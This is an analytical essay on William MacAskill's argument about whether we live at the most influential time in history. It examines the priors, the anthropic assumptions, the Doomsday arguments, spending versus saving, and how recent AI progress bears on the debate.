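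MacAskill's chapter gives more reasons for a major update. While civilisation occupies one planet, a single disaster could end it, a given sum of money is a larger share of all resources, and one person can contact almost anyone else at once. But he notes that an asteroid collision has only about a 1 in 100 million chance each year, and that a hostile superintelligence could follow people to other planets. Civilisation may also stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, and even after it spreads through the solar system, messages would take only hours. These limits mostly count against singling out our own lifetimes, and they don't restore a prior of 1 in 100 million.

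MacAskill found it striking that our earliness supports the case for a hinge far more strongly than the familiar arguments about AI do. Another commenter called this a "phantom consideration". Bacteria have outnumbered humans by more than 10^24 to 1, and neutrinos outnumber us by far more. By the same accounting, the fact that we aren't neutrinos would matter over 10^70 times as much as any analysis of AI, yet nobody needs to think about neutrinos to understand AI. The commenter is right, because the huge improbability and the huge update cancel once we take account of who we are.

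MacAskill's points about fishiness and error rates still hold, but in a weaker form. We can keep the invented figures from earlier, in which 10% of people reason poorly about such things and 1% of poor reasoners see a hinge, along with his estimate that the evidence has a Bayes factor of at most 100.

| Prior once we allow for earliness | Good reasoning against poor, if we seem to be at a hinge | Highest posterior with a Bayes factor of 100 |
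|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about even | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 110 | 0.1% |

The last row applies to MacAskill's top million. Even if the top million are all among the first 100 billion people, a random member of those 100 billion has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in the top million. Lukas's figure is much higher because he uses a group of 10 billion, which is closer to a whole generation. Someone who knows that they are educated, rich by historical standards and trying to influence the long-run future can start with a probability well above 1 in 100,000. For everyone else, MacAskill's doubts remain strong. The objection about earliness also doesn't undermine his estimate of the false-alarm rate, because that estimate comes from the last 10,000 years, which are all early.

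### Are we in a simulation?

MacAskill used the simulation argument in 2019. Historians today study the industrial revolution far more than 4th-century Indonesia, and our descendants would presumably simulate the most influential period more than any other. If we seem to live in that period, we are more likely to be in a simulation. Preventing extinction would matter much less in a simulation, because it probably has a short future and its makers could run another. MacAskill concluded that we shouldn't greatly raise our probability that we are both at the hinge and outside a simulation. He was reluctant to rely heavily on this argument and preferred the more mundane explanation that the arguments for a hinge are weak. He left the simulation argument out of the chapter, mainly to save space and keep the chapter academically normal.

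One commenter assigned priors of 0.1% to the hinge, 10% to a simulation, and 1% to other wrong but convincing arguments. If each would make us seem to be at the hinge, the posterior is about 90% for a simulation and 0.9% for a real hinge. If earliness raises the hinge's prior to 1%, its posterior rises to about 8%, but the simulation's is still 83%. The result depends mostly on the 10%, which the commenter offered only as an example.

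The researcher Carl Shulman objected that simulations don't reduce the influence of the people outside them. Suppose that people at the real hinge affect 10^60 future lives and that simulators copy them 10^50 times, while people in an ordinary period affect 10^55 lives and have 10^42 copies. Dividing influence by copies gives 10^10 for the hinge and 10^13 for the ordinary period, which makes the hinge look less important. But the originals and their copies can't tell themselves apart and will presumably choose alike, so the comparison should use total influence, which is 100,000 times greater at the hinge. Shulman allowed that the conclusion might be different if most of the value in history were inside simulations.

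Another commenter traced MacAskill's conclusion to combining SSA with a decision theory that counts only the effects of your own act. SIA removes the problem because it gives more weight to worlds with more copies of you, which offsets the lower chance of being the original in them. MacAskill accepts SIA, so he should probably agree with Shulman here.

### Mogensen's Doomsday Redux

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen starts from the belief that we are important and concludes that humanity will probably die out soon. He calls this argument Doomsday Redux. He defines your importance as the largest expected difference, for better or worse, that any action open to you could make to the value of history. This resembles MacAskill's influentialness, except that it also counts the power to do harm.

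He uses the same totals as before, 100 billion or 100 trillion people, with a 5% prior for the smaller one. He then supposes that 10 billion people live during the time of perils and that they are the only highly important people. They are 10% of the smaller total but only 0.01% of the larger one. By SSA, you are therefore 1,000 times more likely to be highly important if the smaller total is correct, and learning that you are raises the probability of near extinction from 5% to 98%. In *Summary*, a short account of the paper, Harris notes that the probability is still about 96% if the smaller total is doubled.

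Mogensen argues that SIA does not cancel this shift, as it does in the ordinary Doomsday Argument. He starts with SIA, which favours the larger total by a factor of 1,000. You then notice that you are here, now, in a place that exactly one person occupies under either total. By SSA, this favours the smaller total by a factor of 1,000, which cancels the effect of SIA. Your birth rank adds no further evidence, since being here now already entails that you live before anyone who exists only if the total is larger. But being here now doesn't entail that you are important. Mogensen concludes that your importance still favours the smaller total by a factor of 1,000, and that cancelling this with SIA would count SIA twice.

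Mogensen's own model gives a different answer if we ask how likely someone is to be important, given that they already know they are among the first 100 billion people. He doesn't make this calculation.

| | If 100 billion ever live | If 100 trillion ever live | Bayes factor for the smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are among the first 100 billion | certain | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| You are important, given that you are among them | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
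| Both | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

Once you know roughly where you are in history, your importance gives you no further evidence. Mogensen is right that your location doesn't entail your importance, but that isn't enough to make importance further evidence. Suppose that at the workshop one of the first ten badges wins a free book, and no later badge does. If you have badge 7, your chance of winning is 1 in 10 whether the organisers booked the room or the hall, so winning gives you no further evidence about which they booked.

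Mogensen counts the same factor of 1,000 twice, once for your location and again for your importance. He grants that if you had learned of your importance first, your location would be the evidence that SIA couldn't cancel. He should have seen this as a sign of the error, since Bayesian updating gives the same result in any order. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the smaller total by a factor of 1,000. SIA cancels that factor, which returns the probability of near extinction to 5%.

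Doomsday Redux regains some force if later people might be more important than we are. The important people here are the 10 billion most important ever. If the larger future has a 50% chance that all of them live after the first 100 billion people, then your chance of being important, given that you are among those first 100 billion, is 10% under the smaller total and 5% under the larger one. The Bayes factor of 2 raises the probability of near extinction from 5% to about 9.5%. The size of this update depends on how influence changes over time, the same question left open in Lukas's P(E | H).

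Mogensen also considered three ways to resist the gloomy conclusion. The first is that extinction risk might stay as high as it is now, so that our position isn't unusual. But at 15% per century, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 3,000 years, which is also a gloomy conclusion. The second is that the risk might fall and then rise again when the stars burn out. The people alive then would face as much danger as we do, but they would be less important because they would have far fewer future lives to save. He leaned towards the third, that we have almost no power over the long-run future, like a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid come down. We may well be that powerless, but if the calculation above is right, Doomsday Redux gives little reason to think so.

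### Does footnote 21 work?

MacAskill's claim in footnote 21 of his chapter is narrower than the one in Mogensen's paper. He says the question of our influence stays open even if SIA neutralises the Doomsday Argument, and he is right. SIA changes the odds between a world of 100 billion people and a world of 100 trillion, but it doesn't settle who is influential within the larger one. Someone certain that the future is vast would have no use for the Doomsday Argument but would still need to work out how influential we are.

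However, the footnote doesn't justify the tiny prior. SIA neutralises the Doomsday Argument only in combination with your early birth rank. Anyone who relies on SIA has therefore already used the fact that they are early, and should also use that fact when asking who is influential in the larger world. With 100 trillion people, the chance of being among the million most influential then rises from 1 in 100 million to as much as 1 in 100,000. MacAskill treats earliness as evidence elsewhere in the chapter, so this objection applies more to the footnote than to his overall method. His reference to Mogensen for an in-depth explanation is less helpful, because the distinctive part of Mogensen's argument fails.

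The two arguments are harder to separate for people who reject SIA. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who holds a rival view must accept the Doomsday Argument. If so, these people should already doubt that the future is vast, and that doubt would make MacAskill's joint claim improbable even without considering influence.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, argues that the Doomsday Argument works even under SIA. He pictures each planet as an urn of numbered balls and pours all the balls together before drawing one. Drawing a low number is evidence that urns tend to be small, however many balls there are in total, so favouring hypotheses with more observers makes no difference. From this he estimates a 0.2% annual risk of global catastrophe. But he treats the total number of observers as independent of the size of each civilisation, so smaller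 civilisations must be more numerous. If we hold the number of civilisations fixed instead, larger civilisations mean more observers, and SIA favours them in proportion to their size, which cancels the Doomsday Argument's shift towards smaller ones. Simpson's result is therefore not a general objection to footnote 21.

### Who belongs in the reference class?

Anyone making either argument must also decide whether future digital minds and heavily altered descendants of humans, often called posthumans, belong in the reference class. If they don't, the Doomsday Argument is much less alarming. It then predicts only that few more people *like us* will live, which could come true because our descendants turn into something else. Bostrom's objection that the argument needs strong assumptions about the class is especially serious here, because the choice of class changes which event is predicted.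 Mogensen replies that all inductive reasoning has to choose classes, but this doesn't help us decide which event to expect.

Simpson considers the reference class problem harmless. As an example, he ranks everyone by the latitude of their birth and asks how many people were born north of him. He was born at about 56 degrees north and can treat himself as a random Scot, Briton, European or human, and each choice gives a reasonable estimate for that group. He thinks the error is choosing a group, such as everyone born since the invention of nuclear weapons, after seeing where you fall in it. This is a good defence of making several forecasts, but a forecast about biological humans is still not a forecast about extinction.

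MacAskill's opening prior depends just as much on which minds are counted. Suppose that a trillion trillion minds will ever exist, and only 10 trillion of them are biological humans. The chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 10^18 if every mind counts, but 1 in 10 million if only humans count and the top million are all human. MacAskill has a better way of choosing whom to count than the Doomsday Argument does, because his question is who could do the most good with a unit of resources. Digital minds that could receive and spend resources belong in that comparison, whether or not they resemble us.

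In the exchange with Lukas, MacAskill proposed counting every moment of experience of every conscious being. Many animals lived before us, so we would then be less early, and he thought the update from earliness would be much smaller. But this only postpones the update until you take into account that you are human. Suppose adding animals to Lukas's example raises the number of early observers from 10^11 to 10^21. Even if the 10 billion most influential observers are all early humans, an early observer now has only a 1 in 100 billion chance of being one of them. Once you notice that you are an early human and not an early insect, the chance is 1 in 10 again.

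Once we condition on everything we know about ourselves, MacAskill's question depends much less on the reference class than the Doomsday Argument does under SSA alone. In the Doomsday Argument, adding trillions of conscious probes to the reference class changes the forecast even for someone who knows they are human.

MacAskill's choice of property is open to a similar worry. One commenter pointed out that a sweeping hypothesis about the future has many implications, so a critic can pick the one that looks least probable. The more implications there are, the easier it is to find an improbable one, and the less finding it counts against the hypothesis. The commenter was unsure how much this mattered. MacAskill can reply that he chose influentialness because it bears on whether to spend resources now, which is a better reason than its low prior. But he also chose how to define it, and several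 other definitions would have weakened his argument.

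## What the dispute means for the urgency of work on AI

On the view that MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, people will eventually build an AI that can improve its own intelligence. Within days or weeks, it might become more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The AI, or whoever controls it, could then decide what happens to every resource within reach. Its arrival would be the decisive moment in history, so MacAskill concludes that anyone who can't believe we are among the most influential people ever has to reject the whole account.

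Someone who accepts MacAskill's prior can still believe that superintelligence will settle the course of a vast future. They could expect it in 500 years, or expect it soon and doubt that anyone alive can steer it. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* allows for the second option because it distinguishes how pivotal a time is from how much people can do about it. MacAskill's argument is aimed at a combination of three beliefs: that superintelligence is coming soon, that it will settle the course of a vast future, and that we are unusually able to affect how it goes. That combination is also the usual case for treating AI safety as urgent.

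### How much the prior decides

MacAskill's estimate of how often people see false signs of a hinge limited the Bayes factor to about 100. That factor leads to very different posterior probabilities depending on the prior.

| Claim | Prior | Posterior with a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| You are among the million most influential of 100 trillion people | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in a million |
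| You are among the million most influential of 100 billion people | 1 in 100,000 | about 0.1% |
| A pivotal event happens in the next century (Ord, Jeffreys prior) | 2.5% | about 72% |
| A pivotal event happens in the next century (Ord, Laplace's rule) | 5% | about 84% |

The last two rows concern a different claim from the first two. An 84% chance of extinction or lock-in this century doesn't mean that you can do much about it, or more than someone born in 2080 could. The Bayes factor may also be different, since false signs of extinction or lock-in could be more or less common than false signs of a hinge.

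A low posterior also affects what to do less than one might expect. MacAskill wrote in 2019 that longtermists should plausibly still put significant resources into the work that would be best if the hinge hypothesis were true, whether its probability is 30% or 0.1%. His own estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, so he was not arguing that people should stop working on AI risk. He was asking how they should divide their resources between near-term risks and "buck-passing", meaning saving money or building a movement for others to use later.

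This concession less clearly covers a probability of 1 in a million, because MacAskill's chapter lists how to value tiny chances of enormous benefits among the questions that moral theory has not yet answered.

### Spending now or saving for later

The case for saving starts with compound interest. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Much of that growth would only match the growth of the world economy, but if the return is one percentage point above the economy's growth rate, the fund's share of the economy still grows about sevenfold. Two centuries are a tiny part of a future that may last billions of years, so a longtermist loses little by waiting unless something decisive happens in the meantime.

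A toy model shows how the prior affects the choice between spending now and saving. Suppose a pivotal event happens this century with some probability, and if it doesn't, an equally tractable one will certainly come in 200 years. Suppose also that what a fund can achieve depends on its share of the world economy. If the probability is 84%, money spent now is worth 0.84 units. Money saved has only a 16% chance of being useful but does seven times as much, so it is worth 1.12 units, and saving is narrowly better. Now add a 1% chance each year that the fund collapses or falls into the wrong hands. This roughly cancels the sevenfold gain, and spending now is worth more than five times as much as saving. But if the probability of an event this century is 0.1%, saving is worth several hundred times as much as spending now, even with that risk.

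The prior therefore matters a great deal, but so do the security of the fund and how quickly extra money loses its effect. In Trammell's model, when to give depends on how influential the time is, how much money there is, and how quickly returns diminish.

This decision depends on the weaker claim that compares us only with the people of the next thousand years, which MacAskill calls Restricted-HH. His main objection to it doesn't need a tiny prior. Living early, on one planet and during fast growth doesn't favour us over people in 2200, because the same will probably be true of them. (MacAskill is also reluctant to stop at a thousand years, since even a small chance of passing a fund on for longer could have great expected value.)

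*Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* criticizes the chapter for giving no real numbers for either version of the hypothesis. But Restricted-HH isn't quite the right question for a donor anyway. Being the most influential person of the millennium would not be enough to justify spending now if someone in 200 years could do half as much with each unit of money and would have seven times as many. It isn't necessary either, because a donor who can't safely pass money on should spend it, however ordinary their position.

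In his own examples, MacAskill compares the donor and the recipient directly. Suppose your best option today is worth 1 unit of value. If a future recipient has a 50% chance of an option worth 2 and a 50% chance of one worth 0.5, passing the money on is worth 1.25, and you should save. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, saving is worth 0.65, and you should spend. You don't have to treat yourself as a random member of a population to make this comparison, because you know who you are and roughly who would inherit the money.

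Shlegeris pointed out that the sampling argument also counts against saving. If money compounds for centuries, investing it gives early people an enormous advantage over everyone who comes later. A fund growing at 5% a year for a thousand years would multiply by a factor of about 10^21. A random person would be very unlikely to have such an opportunity, just as they would be very unlikely to live at the hinge.

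MacAskill's definition avoids a formal contradiction because influentialness covers only direct spending. He acknowledges that if investments compound reliably, earlier generations can always do more good by investing. But then he can't argue that we should prefer saving because we are unlikely to be important. The case for saving has to depend on expected returns and on what later people will be able to do.

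### Does influence grow with knowledge?

MacAskill's second argument against the claim that we live at the hinge of history is inductive, and he presents it as evidence that should count whatever your prior is. People's influence has risen over time, mainly because they know more and have better opportunities. Knowledge and opportunities will probably keep improving, so we should expect the people who could inherit our resources to be more influential than we are.

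MacAskill's main comparison is with a well-educated European in 1600, who might have believed that witches could summon storms and that mice arose spontaneously in piles of straw. They knew nothing of most threats to humanity and could have done little about them. Their moral beliefs also permitted slavery and the torture of heretics. Most of us would rather they had left us their money than tried to improve the long-run future themselves. MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1970, who lived before scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter and before Parfit made population ethics a serious field.

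The argument depends partly on whether you think values improve. A Victorian who cared only about promoting Victorian values would have had good reason to spend their money at once, or to leave it to a foundation bound to those values. MacAskill leans towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, so he expects later people to understand better what is worth doing. He still thinks the waiting should end at some point, because knowledge will eventually grow more slowly and each delay leaves less of the future to influence.

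Mogensen raises several problems in a 2022 reply. The first is that the argument implies we are more influential than everyone who lived before us, which is itself improbable under SSA. MacAskill would have to overcome that low prior too, and he says little about whether people in, say, 1200 were more influential than people in 800.

MacAskill also says that we should use our own probabilities when we judge how much expected good someone could do. This raises a puzzle, because by our probabilities a person in 1600 may have had excellent options that they were too ignorant to notice. Mogensen suggests asking what past people would have chosen if they had tried to do the most good, given their own beliefs, and then using our beliefs to judge the result. This seems to capture what MacAskill meant.

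The distinction between spending and investing is harder to fix. MacAskill counts using your time to create more impartial altruists as investment, yet he seems to count changing a society's values through religious institutions as direct spending. Mogensen considers defining investment as any use of resources aimed at the distant future, but then everything a longtermist does would be investment. This is a practical problem for work on AI, since training a researcher who will work on AI safety in ten years could count as either spending or investment.

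Mogensen's most damaging point is that we can't tell whether to spend or save from a rising trend in the value of spending. If the value of saving had risen too, and had always equalled the value of spending, influentialness would have risen throughout history, but nobody would ever have had a reason to prefer saving. MacAskill compares spending in 1600 with spending today, when he needs to compare spending with saving at each date.

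The comparison with 1600 still supports the more modest claim that ignorance can make early action wasteful. Shlegeris accepts a version of this. He expects the year the first superintelligence is built to be more influential than 2020 was, and thinks people can work on AI risk more effectively as that year approaches. But he concludes that they should build up a field of AI safety researchers for that moment, which is very different from saving for centuries for an unknown purpose. He also doubts that influence can keep rising for long. If it rises because danger is rising, the danger must eventually fall almost to zero for humanity to have a long future.

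### Can our time be special?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to reduce suspicion of claims about our importance. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), he argues that AI could bring about a technological explosion this century, and that our descendants could then spread through the galaxy. He admits that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur, and says that for years this was probably his main reason for doubting it, but he thinks the alternatives are strange too.

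Someone more conservative might expect the expansion to take 100,000 years. On the galaxy's multibillion-year timeline, that date is indistinguishable from 2100, and we would still be among the first people in an immense civilisation. A sceptic might say the expansion will never happen. Karnofsky gives this more than a 50% chance, but he thinks being nearly certain of it would require extraordinary confidence about the limits of technology, the choices of our descendants or the inevitability of extinction.

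One commenter objected that this does not answer the fishiness argument, because the strangeness of a 100,000-year wait does not affect how often people wrongly conclude that they live at the hinge. People may be far more drawn to the idea that the hinge falls in their own lifetime than 150,000 years from now.

The commenter later used Karnofsky's point. Suppose we have good reason to give at least a 20% chance to the hinge falling within the next 10,000 years. If it does, this century might have a 1 in 100 chance of being the one. The prior for this century is then 0.2%, and a Bayes factor of 100 would raise it to about 17%, provided that the evidence wasn't already used to reach the 20%. This is a better reply than saying that every view is wild. But Karnofsky acknowledges that the conservative view lacks the same urgency for our generation, and most of the dispute about AI concerns the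 step from the next 10,000 years to this century.

Another commenter argued that we should ask how to act, not what to believe. If Alice finds herself elected president of a country with 10^100 citizens, she is far more likely to be deluded than to be president. The citizens would still want anyone in her position to act as president, because the country needs one and the deluded do little harm. The analogy is persuasive only if mistakes about the hinge also do little harm. If many generations wrongly believe they live at the hinge, each spends money that could have grown for later use.

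The essayist Freddie deBoer defended the suspicion in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024). He conservatively assumes that humans have existed for 300,000 years, and he counts 100 years as a long life. A lifetime is then about 0.033% of human history (he mistakenly gives 0.33%), and he sees no reason to think that this fraction is special. He also argues that technological progress has slowed since about 1970, and that people overrate their own times because they want to be important. His description of AI as mainly a source of mediocre student essays and fantasy football logos is now badly outdated, but the argument from lifespans doesn't depend on it.

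The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that different events call for different clocks. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over calendar time, so deBoer's fraction is right for them. Great playwrights are spread over people, and about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Inventions are spread over technological and economic progress. Measured by the logarithm of world output, about 20% of that progress has happened in deBoer's lifetime, and by a measure of productivity about 15%. Alexander takes 15% as the chance that the greatest advance so far falls within a lifetime like deBoer's. Changes as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions have happened twice, so he doubles this to get about a 30% chance of another in our lifetimes. (Two independent 15% chances give about 28%.)

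Alexander is right that calendar time is the wrong measure for inventions. But his figures describe our share of progress *so far*, while the hinge hypothesis compares us with everyone still to come. If most technological progress lies ahead, our share of the total is smaller. MacAskill's point that fast growth can't last for 10,000 years narrows the difference between the two shares, because it means our lifetimes contain a much larger share of all progress than of all time.

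Alexander saw the same difficulty when he turned to extinction. If the world ended tomorrow, about 7% of everyone who had ever lived would have been right to expect the end in their lifetime. That isn't the probability that the world will end in our lifetimes, because trillions of people might follow us. He suspected that the Doomsday Argument could supply the missing step, but wasn't sure how. The argument needs a prior for the total population to do so, and SIA would then cancel the shift toward early extinction. His 30% concerns a technological revolution, not anyone's power to direct one, and it isn't a doomsday result.

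### AI progress and MacAskill's later views

MacAskill objected in 2020 that the case for a hinge rested on informal arguments. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he suggested that civilisation can still be shaped but may soon become fixed for a long time. He was changing his emphasis more than retracting his view, since his chapter had already allowed that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years.

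MacAskill stated a clearer change of mind in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, when the host, Rob Wiblin, asked about his scepticism about the hinge. He had by then come to take seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He had also changed his view of how to reason about such questions. His earlier argument took what forecasters call the outside view, which expects broad trends to continue and our time to be ordinary. The inside view relies on a detailed understanding of what drives events. He said that people he knew who used the inside view had been consistently right about the coronavirus, the timing of vaccines, solar power and AI.

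The programme's heading for this passage describes MacAskill as "wrong(ish)", but his answer was more limited. He gave no new probability for the hinge hypothesis and did not withdraw his argument for saving. He also admitted that his comparison of the two methods was informal and that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, don't share many of his current views.

A good track record does weaken the fishiness argument, which relies on the chance that we are reasoning badly. If that chance fell from 10%, the invented figure used earlier, to 1%, good reasoning would be about ten times likelier than poor reasoning with a prior of 1 in 1,000, but poor reasoning would still be ten times likelier with a prior of 1 in 100,000. MacAskill was also recalling successes among people he knew, so a systematic count might show a worse record.

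The evidence about AI itself is more important. MacAskill told Wiblin that models were already doing fairly well on tests of machine learning research, and that researchers had documented rapid growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. This largely answers his complaint of 2020. He also offered an argument that, unlike the older one from economic growth, applies specifically to our lifetimes. He said investment in AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so the next five to ten years "really are a special time" for progress.

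But this argument shows only that the decade is special for AI progress, which is one part of the case for a hinge. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within 20 years, a 20% chance that it causes a lock-in if it arrives, and a 25% chance that we are better placed than later people to affect that lock-in. The chance of all three is 0.5%. If new evidence raises the first figure to 90%, the total rises to 4.5%, and it can't exceed 5% unless the other two figures also change. Benchmark results and spending trends provide little evidence about those two.

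MacAskill now works on what he calls AGI preparedness, where AGI means AI as capable as humans. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, forcing people to make consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. They expect this speed-up once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if AI doesn't improve itself and computing power stops growing. The challenges they list include value lock-in, AI takeover and new weapons.

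In the interview, MacAskill illustrated the problem by imagining the last century happening ten times faster. Three months would separate the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last little more than a day. In 2020 he had treated rapid change as a reason to think longtermists have less influence, because it makes long-term plans unreliable. But rapid change could also make preparation more valuable, since there would be little time to think once a crisis began.

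This picture also weakens the inductive argument. Later people usually know more, but they can't use that knowledge on decisions that others have already made. MacAskill thinks people can leave many of the coming problems, but not all, to advanced AI once it exists and shares their aims. Compound interest also adds far less over a short wait. At 5% a year, a fund grows 17,000-fold in 200 years but only 1.6-fold in ten. Someone who expects the decisive years to come within a decade might still keep money in reserve for them, but can't cite centuries of growth as a reason to put off the work.
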